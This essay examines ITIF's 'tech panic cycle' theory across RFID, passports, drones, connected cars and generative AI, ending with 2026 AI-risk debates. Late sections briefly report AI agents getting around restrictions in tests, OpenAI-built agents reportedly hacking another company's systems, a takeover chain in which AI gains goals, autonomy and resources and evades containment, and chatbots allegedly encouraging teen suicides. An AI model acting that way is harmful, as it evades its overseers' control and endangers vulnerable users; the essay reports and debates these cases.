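Google searches for RFID peaked around 2007, a reasonable date for the Height of Hysteria. Protests then died down, apart from occasional flare-ups over school identity tags and driving licences. In *RFID* (2013), ITIF still blamed privacy fundamentalists for California's retreat from chipped licences. The public has moved on, since RFID is now in toll passes, transit cards, pets and supply chains, and hardly anyone discusses it.

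ITIF's explanation of the decline doesn't fit so well. In the third stage, people are supposed to lose their fear as they become familiar with the technology. But Frith points out that the protests faded before shops widely tagged individual goods. Shoppers can't have learned from experience that tagged clothes were harmless when few shops sold any. They may have learned something from toll passes and transit cards, but these don't reveal what a person buys. Thierer's crowding-out explanation fits the timing better.

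### What a count of articles measures

Castro illustrated the RFID panic with a chart of the number of articles on RFID and privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015. Such a count measures how much journalists wrote about a subject, whether their articles spread a fear or mocked it.

The count may fall because the fear was baseless, but it may equally fall because companies fixed the problem, a legislature banned the worst uses, or editors found something newer. In Thierer's account, that is often another panic. The share of all RFID articles that mentioned privacy would be a better measure of attention, since interest in RFID of any kind might have dropped at the same time, but it would not show whether the fear was justified.

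Finding out whether the fears were mistaken requires comparing the advocates' predictions with what happened. The Daily Mail's decade ended in 2016 without a chipped population, so that fear was wrong. The ACLU's worry about linking purchases to people is harder to judge. Companies came to hold detailed records of what individuals buy and where they go, but they gather them mostly through phones, web browsing and payment cards. Frith remarks that RFID data may look quaint beside these profiles. The advocates picked the wrong device but were roughly right about the outcome, yet on a chart of RFID articles this looks like a fear fading.

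ITIF also cited opinion surveys in *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016), noting that 54 per cent of Americans now accepted workplace cameras to catch thieves, compared with 15 per cent in a 2005 study. In 2004, 52 per cent had worried about how much information supermarkets collected through loyalty cards, while 32 per cent in the new survey found it unacceptable to exchange data for savings. ITIF acknowledged that the surveys used different methods. The loyalty card questions also measured different things, since someone can worry about a card and still take the discount.

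### Do warnings prevent the harm?

The best reply to ITIF came from the office of New Zealand's privacy commissioner. Henwood (2015), in *Panic in Privacy City*, accepted that alarm rises and falls in roughly the way Castro and McQuinn describe, but said they had ignored its effects. Businesses learn from each scare where the dangers are and design around them, which helps make later products more respectful of privacy and may be why some fears don't come true.

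The commissioner, Edwards (2016), repeated the argument in *Making privacy work in the digital world* and added the case of Uber. Staff at the ride-hailing company could watch customers move around a city in what they called "God's view", and showed one passenger's journey on a screen at a party. After the scandal, Uber encrypted location data and limited which employees could see it.

American electronic passports are a good test of the argument because the criticism came before the product. The State Department originally planned to put the holder's details on an RFID chip without encryption, so a stranger with a suitable reader could have copied them unnoticed. It received more than 2,000 public comments, nearly all hostile. Before issuing the passports to the public in 2006, it added shielding to the cover and a lock on the chip, which now releases its data only after an officer opens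 the passport and scans the printed page. *Radio Frequency Identification (RFID) Systems*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, confirms that the department made changes to address privacy and security concerns.

Henwood is right about the passport. The flaw was real, critics pointed it out, and the government corrected it. Anyone who cites the lack of a passport-skimming epidemic as proof of a false alarm leaves out that correction. The case doesn't vindicate everything the critics wanted, since many opposed any RFID in passports and the corrected version has worked well enough. We also can't tell from it how many people would have suffered without the correction. Henwood's argument needs a specific change that can be traced to the warning, because campaigners can always claim that their campaign prevented a disaster. The passport correction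 meets that requirement, but the laws against forced implants may have prevented something that nobody was going to do.

ITIF's sympathisers also cite caller ID. The Niskanen Center's *Against Privacy Fundamentalism in the United States* recalls predictions, made when caller ID was new, that people would stop making anonymous calls to the police. Telephone companies let callers block their number, which dealt with much of the problem.

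### Fading because people give up

Concern can also fade because people become resigned rather than reassured. In June 2015, three months before ITIF's report, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper of the University of Pennsylvania published *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, based on a survey of about 1,500 American adults. They found that 58 per cent both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. The researchers called this resignation. A resigned person will go on using a loyalty card, and ITIF would interpret that as satisfaction.

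Other surveys also make it risky to infer attitudes from use. NCSES's *Americans’ Attitudes Toward Information Privacy in the World of Big Data* cites a 2015 finding that 74 per cent of Americans thought it very important to control who can get information about them, though they readily share it. In New Zealand, Edwards reported that 65 per cent were concerned about privacy in 2016, statistically unchanged since 2012. ITIF could reply that the level holds steady because worry about each new technology replaces worry about the last. But it might equally reflect one lasting concern, about who holds their information, that people apply to each new device.

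### Orben's different cycle

The psychologist Amy Orben agrees with ITIF that these alarms keep coming back, but she explains them differently. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) looked at worries about novels, radio and smartphones, mostly about their effects on the young. In her account, a new technology spreads, parents become anxious, and politicians turn to scientists for an answer. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start from nothing. By the time they have solid results, the public is worrying about something newer.

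In Castro and McQuinn's account, the cycle ends when people try the technology and discover that the advocates were wrong, but in Orben's it often ends with the original question unanswered. ITIF therefore wants policymakers to discount the early warnings, whereas Orben wants research that builds on earlier work and produces evidence soon enough to guide policy. Her account concerns psychology more than privacy, and it doesn't imply that the fears are justified. It does mean that policymakers can learn very little about whether a technology is safe from the fact that people have stopped fearing it.

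### The 2015 placements, ten years on

Castro and McQuinn also placed technologies of the time on their curve. They put facial recognition near the peak and drones on the way up, and included connected cars, which send data over a network. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation did the same for generative AI in 2023.

In 2015 ITIF put facial recognition near the peak of the panic cycle. Millions of people now unlock their phones with their faces, much as ITIF would have expected, but using the technology to identify people in public remains contentious. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and has barred police from using live facial recognition in public spaces except for listed purposes. In December 2025 the British government opened a consultation on a new legal framework for police use. Facial recognition has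 also harmed people. In 2020, after a false match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed.

Drones fit the curve better. The United States had more than a million registered drones in December 2024, and in August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The early worry about neighbours with cameras no longer dominates policy. But alarm about drones hasn't gone away. In late 2024 people in New Jersey reported thousands of mysterious aircraft, which federal agencies identified as lawful drones, planes, helicopters and stars. The episode closely resembled the panics ITIF describes, except that it came when drones were already familiar. A year later, the Federal Communications Commission blocked approval of new foreign-made models on national security grounds.

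ITIF's predictions fared worst on connected cars. In February 2015, Senator Edward Markey reported that carmakers collected large amounts of data on driving history and protected it haphazardly, according to EPIC's *Senator Markey Report Warns of Risks with "Connected Cars"* (2015). The industry already had voluntary principles that required a driver's opt-in consent before a company shared driving-behaviour data with independent third parties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connected Car and Privacy*. In its 2016 article on the Pew survey, ITIF predicted that concern about in-car monitoring for insurance would decline within a few years. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Connected Cars*, McQuinn and Castro (2018) advised governments to rely on transparent industry-led standards for data protection and to restrict "scope creep" by regulators of car privacy.

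General Motors had signed the voluntary principles. In January 2025 the FTC accused the company of collecting drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with records of hard braking and speeding, and of selling the data without drivers' informed consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. General Motors settled, so no court tested the allegations. The final order, issued in January 2026, bars the company from giving such data to those agencies for five years.

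None of this measures public opinion, so it can't refute ITIF's forecast that worry would decline. But drivers who worried in 2016 that monitoring would affect their insurance had good reason to. ITIF could say that the FTC waited for clear harm and then acted, just as Castro recommended. But the wait was long, and the company didn't stop sharing the data with two of the agencies until March 2024, after New York Times reporting had alarmed the company's customers.

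## Generative AI as a tech panic, 2023 to 2026

ITIF applied its curve to generative AI while the scare was still growing. On 1 May 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Grady and Castro (2023) argued in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* that alarm about the technology was following the same path as earlier alarms about novels, records and films. They advised lawmakers to wait until the alarm passed.

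### A cycle for every kind of fear

Grady and Castro kept the four stages of the 2015 curve but extended them from privacy to fears of any kind, including job losses and human extinction. They replaced the "privacy fundamentalists" with "alarmists" and "doomsayers", who they said exaggerate partly because alarm attracts funding. In their version of the last stage, new panics crowd out old ones, as Thierer had suggested in 2011.

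The advice also became stricter. In 2015 Castro and McQuinn had told governments to act on clear harm. The new paper told them to pass no law or regulation aimed directly at generative AI "until they reach the final stage of the tech panic cycle", when the public has stopped worrying. It said any later rules should deal with actual harms.

Grady and Castro blame four groups for every tech panic. They say elites resent a tool that lets ordinary people do what only a few could do before, established industries fear the competition, professional critics need something to warn about, and news media compete for the most frightening headline. As a professional critic they cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone and whose nonprofit received nearly $15 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2020.

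Some of their examples are good. They report that the digital rights group Access Now claimed Microsoft had trained a voice generator by secretly listening to people on Teams, when the recordings came from a public archive. The technology critic Tristan Harris said that nobody was upset when bicycles arrived, but newspapers had accused bicycles of driving people insane. Still, the four forces explain only how an alarm spreads, not whether it is accurate, because an accurate warning would reach the public through the same campaigners and newspapers.

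### Recorded sound, from Edison to the recording ban

Recorded sound is the most useful of the paper's three precedents for AI (the others are printed books and film) because people's jobs were at stake. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. Early machines were not good enough to threaten live music, so few people worried. The Point of Panic came when recordings improved and some artists began to earn their entire living from records. The composer John Philip Sousa complained that machines would degrade singing and discourage people from studying music.

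Sound films and jukeboxes followed, and in 1930 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, asked the federal radio regulator to limit the playing of records on air, but the regulator refused. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz, which records had helped to spread, for delinquency, suicide and murder, and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. Grady and Castro call this the height of hysteria and acknowledge that it accompanied and fuelled a racial panic about Black music.

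By 1942 recordings filled 55.9 per cent of the music time on 796 American radio stations, and that year the union banned its members from recording. In a poll, 73 per cent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. It eventually lifted the ban in return for royalties, and on this account the fear then deflated.

Live music survived, and jazz doesn't rot teeth. But the paper also calls the fear of job losses "clearly unfounded", which is wrong about the thousands of musicians cinemas had employed to accompany silent films. Sound films put most of them out of work within a few years.

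The story also fits badly with the advice to wait. Sousa had complained that manufacturers copied composers' work without paying, and Grady and Castro accept that this was a legitimate issue. Congress dealt with it in the Copyright Act of 1909, which entitled composers to a fee for each mechanical copy. The Act came close to the Point of Panic and decades before the last stage. American law still contains a version of the rule.

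Film is a better example for ITIF. The paper describes a Danish minister telling police chiefs in 1907 to watch for corrupting pictures, and British councils banning the gangster film *Scarface* in 1932. These cases contradict the paper's remark that policymakers in earlier panics "were unlikely to do much to regulate" the technology, but they support the claim that frightened authorities make poor rules.

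### Books and films as precedents for AI

Grady and Castro chose these precedents because, like generative AI, they had a wide range of uses, enabled new kinds of content, and made content cheaper to produce. The comparison works for complaints about content. Victorian critics thought there were too many bad books and that cheap novels corrupted the young, and people now say much the same about machine-written text.

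But the public came to accept all three media, so these examples could only show fears fading. A list of asbestos and PCBs, which Maynard had raised in the 2015 dispute, would show fears growing as the evidence came in. A policymaker cannot determine from either list whether AI belongs with the media or with asbestos and PCBs.

The precedents also cover only some of the risks. They suggest that a new medium can destroy one occupation while the wider trade survives, but a gramophone could only play music, and generative AI can do parts of many jobs at once. They are also a poor guide to misuse, because a book may contain dangerous instructions but can't adapt them to the reader or carry them out. They don't cover loss of control at all, because no novel or film can act by itself. One of the paper's lessons is headed "This Time Is Not Different", but the evidence under it is that people made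 similar complaints before, which doesn't show that the technologies are similar.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make closer comparisons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also changed most of the economy, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Their argument supports ITIF's doubts about superintelligence. It gives less support to the advice to wait, because governments wrote safety rules for electricity while it was still spreading. Schlott (2026) made the broadest argument from history, that technology makes lives better, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written in November for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That can be true of technology in general and still be weak evidence about a particular risk.

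### What waiting would mean

In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the Rising Panic stage, approaching the height of hysteria. Their evidence included lurid headlines, Italy's ban on ChatGPT that March, and an open letter with more than 25,000 signatures asking for a pause in AI development. They accepted cybersecurity threats, deepfakes (convincing fake images, sound or video of real people) and intellectual property questions as real risks. In ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”*, Grady complained that misinformation about the tools was drawing attention away from these risks. The paper also described misinformation produced with AI as a legitimate but exaggerated risk.

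If one of the fears is justified, the harm continues, people keep worrying about it, and the last stage never arrives. A legislator who followed the advice would then never act in the case where action was most needed. If the fear did fade, the legislator would be free to act just as voters lost interest.

The cycle has no set timetable. In the paper's history of books, the first stage lasts more than 350 years, from Gutenberg to Samuel Taylor Coleridge's complaints in 1817.

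ITIF's best answer is that hasty rules also do harm. In early 2023 European lawmakers drafted amendments to the EU's AI Act that would have classed text generators as "high risk". The bill had sorted AI by its use, but the amendments would have put a tool for writing birthday poems in the same category as one for screening job applicants. Delay also harms people whom nobody can identify, such as patients who would have benefited from a treatment that AI helped find. The proposed pause covered only laws aimed directly at generative AI, so existing laws on fraud, negligence and copyright would still apply.

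These are good reasons to write rules carefully, but they don't show that lawmakers must wait for the public to calm down. The EU dropped the blanket "high risk" label before passing the Act in 2024, and gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties. Italy's ban lasted about a month, and OpenAI restored the service after adding privacy information and an age check.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest a different way to avoid hasty rules, in which the government avoids overregulation in the short term while building its ability to act later. They argue in an excerpt published by LawAI, a legal research institute, that building this capacity "will take years", so a government that starts only once AI is transformative will be too late. This approach would protect most of what ITIF wants to protect without assuming that fear of AI will pass.

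### Concern after three years

In the third stage of the cycle, people lose their fear as they take up the new tool. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* reports that use rose from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in February 2026, although the survey question changed slightly in between.

Pew has also asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, as reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

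| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, but the large jump in concern came later, between December 2022 and August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Grady and Castro were right that worry was rising when they wrote, and it has not fallen since. Now 9 per cent of adults are more excited than concerned, half the share in 2021.

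Overall concern has held steady, but since 2023 it has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, much as ITIF would expect, and risen by 13 points among adults under 30, even though most of them use chatbots. Pew also found that 71 per cent of all adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

A lawmaker who took the advice to wait in 2023 would still be waiting. None of this refutes the cycle, because ITIF never said how long a panic should last. It also doesn't show that the concern is justified. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" may be terrified of extinction or mildly worried about finding work.

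### A death in Belgium and a senator's chemistry

In March 2023 the Brussels Times reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after talking with a chatbot. Grady and Castro accused the newspaper of "dangerously implying a causal link" and of repeating what people had once said about novels. They had described an 1897 article that blamed "sentimental novels" for a 16-year-old girl's suicide. They were right that a single news report can't establish a cause. But unlike a novel, a chatbot may respond to a person in distress for hours, so the mistake about novels was a poor reason to dismiss the report.

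Families have since brought similar cases to court. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and psychological harm (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The first lawsuit concerned 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. The court filings contain no admission of liability. Character.AI had already announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters.

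OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and they list the encouragement of suicide among the harms (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

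The settlements and accusations were reason enough to investigate whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths, but they don't prove that one did. ITIF could point out that the Character.AI families relied on older law, such as negligence and product liability, so no AI-specific statute was necessary. But such lawsuits usually begin only after somebody has been harmed.

In the chemistry example, Senator Christopher Murphy said in 2023 that ChatGPT had decided to "teach itself" advanced chemistry. Grady and Castro rightly objected that it had decided nothing, but they also claimed that it had not learned the rules of chemistry and was "only parroting pre-existing writing about it". That claim looks much too strong now. Murphy was wrong about how the model had learned, but he had noticed a real ability that ITIF dismissed. In Nature in December 2023, Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist,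 a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that looked up methods, planned reactions and ran them with laboratory robots. In 2024 Jablonka and colleagues found that an older model, GPT-3, could predict properties of molecules and materials after some further training on chemical data, often as well as purpose-built software.

### What ITIF argued in 2026

ITIF's founder was still using the language of the panic cycle in February 2026. In *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?*, Atkinson (2026) wrote that inflated expectations about AI were now mostly about how bad things would get, and called this the "tech panic cycle". He urged Congress not to give in to "the Luddites" who wanted to tax and regulate AI. He also listed more than a dozen complaints about AI as "incorrect", including that it powers misinformation and steals artists' work, although the 2023 paper had accepted misinformation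 and intellectual property as legitimate concerns.

Atkinson added that new technology "has never led to fewer jobs". That is a reasonable summary of total employment over the long run, but some workers, such as the cinema musicians, still lost their jobs. The pattern will hold for AI only if AI, like earlier machines, leaves plenty of other work for people to do.

Atkinson's successor, Castro, has made a more careful case. He called for incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems in an article summarised in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025). ITIF (2026) quoted him in May as saying that "the cyber threat is real", but he wanted companies to counter it with AI-powered defences and opposed new controls on AI.

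When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, Castro replied for ITIF that the ban would sacrifice lower costs and medical advances "based largely on predictions about what AI might become". He also argued that China would carry on regardless. That argument is strong against a ban by one country but weaker against an international agreement.

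He set out his position most fully on 16 September, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He accepts that AI can facilitate fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation, and that researchers have seen AI agents get around restrictions in controlled environments. He writes that these risks warrant "serious investment in security, testing, monitoring, and accountability". He adds that the limits of current systems do not mean superintelligence is "impossible or distant". In 2015 ITIF had said it was beyond debate that full autonomy was a long way off.

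Castro still rejects the odds of extinction some researchers give. He argues that there is no record or model from which to calculate them, and that extinction would require a long chain of events. AI would have to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, and gain autonomy and resources. People would have to fail to contain it, and it would then have to overcome every remaining obstacle. He compares the fear to an earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

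He is right that a figure such as 10 per cent is a personal judgement, but given the lack of data, so is a very low figure. The comparison with the collider is weak because physicists knew that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. Nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligent AI. The unexpected behaviour is also no longer confined to controlled environments. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) recounts how AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems in July, two months before Castro's article.

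By November Castro was urging Congress to combine "sensible safeguards" with faster adoption of AI. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, he supports more federal money for safety research and warns against an alliance of populists on the left and right who want pauses and heavy taxes. He acknowledges that some of their proposals "may address legitimate concerns". An October article listed in ITIF's *Publications* argues that antitrust law should let AI companies work together on safety standards.

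Castro now relies much more on evidence and costs than on the stages of a cycle, and a September article he wrote for National Review has "AI Anxiety" in its title. He still cites past warnings that came to nothing, which was always the core of the argument. Other writers still use the word "panic". Lind (2026) applied it to the fear of extinction in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, attributed calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to risk and disruption found across the political spectrum. Like the longing for a simpler past that Atkinson described, this aversion may motivate some supporters of a ban, but pointing to it doesn't answer their arguments.

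### Warnings from inside the companies

The people warning about AI in 2026 were often building it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in an essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

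The four forces fit these people poorly. They belong to an elite, but one that the new technology created. They don't work for an industry that AI threatens or make their living as critics of technology. The 2023 paper did mention executives who turn against their former employers, but Amodei still runs Anthropic and most of the others have stayed in the industry. News media did amplify the warnings, but they would amplify almost anything Musk or Altman said about extinction.

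In the September article for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro answered that their expertise was "worth considering" but that their position was "hardly new", since Musk had talked in 2014 of summoning a demon. But repeating a warning doesn't make it less accurate, and AI systems had changed a great deal since then. Castro's reply does count against the suspicion that ITIF simply repeats its funders' views, because he openly disagreed with the chief executive of Anthropic, which is on ITIF's current list of supporters.

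A better objection is that chief executives may benefit from sounding frightened. Barrett calls their warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps them avoid government oversight. He cites the writer Brian Merchant's idea of "doom marketing", in which executives advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous. Barrett writes that if Amodei believes development must slow down, he should slow down his own company.

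That is a fair test of sincerity, but a company that slowed down alone might be overtaken by a less careful rival, which is why Amodei wants others to slow down too. The suspicion also applies less well to employees than to chief executives, since many employees own shares in the companies they were asking governments to restrain. And a chief executive with a selfish motive could still be right about the danger.

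Barrett and Castro are both skeptical of warnings about extinction and would first address existing dangers, such as cyberattacks, fraud and disinformation. Castro would respond with testing, research and better defences. Barrett wants Congress to start passing binding rules now, partly as practice for designing ways to shut AI systems down if that ever becomes necessary.
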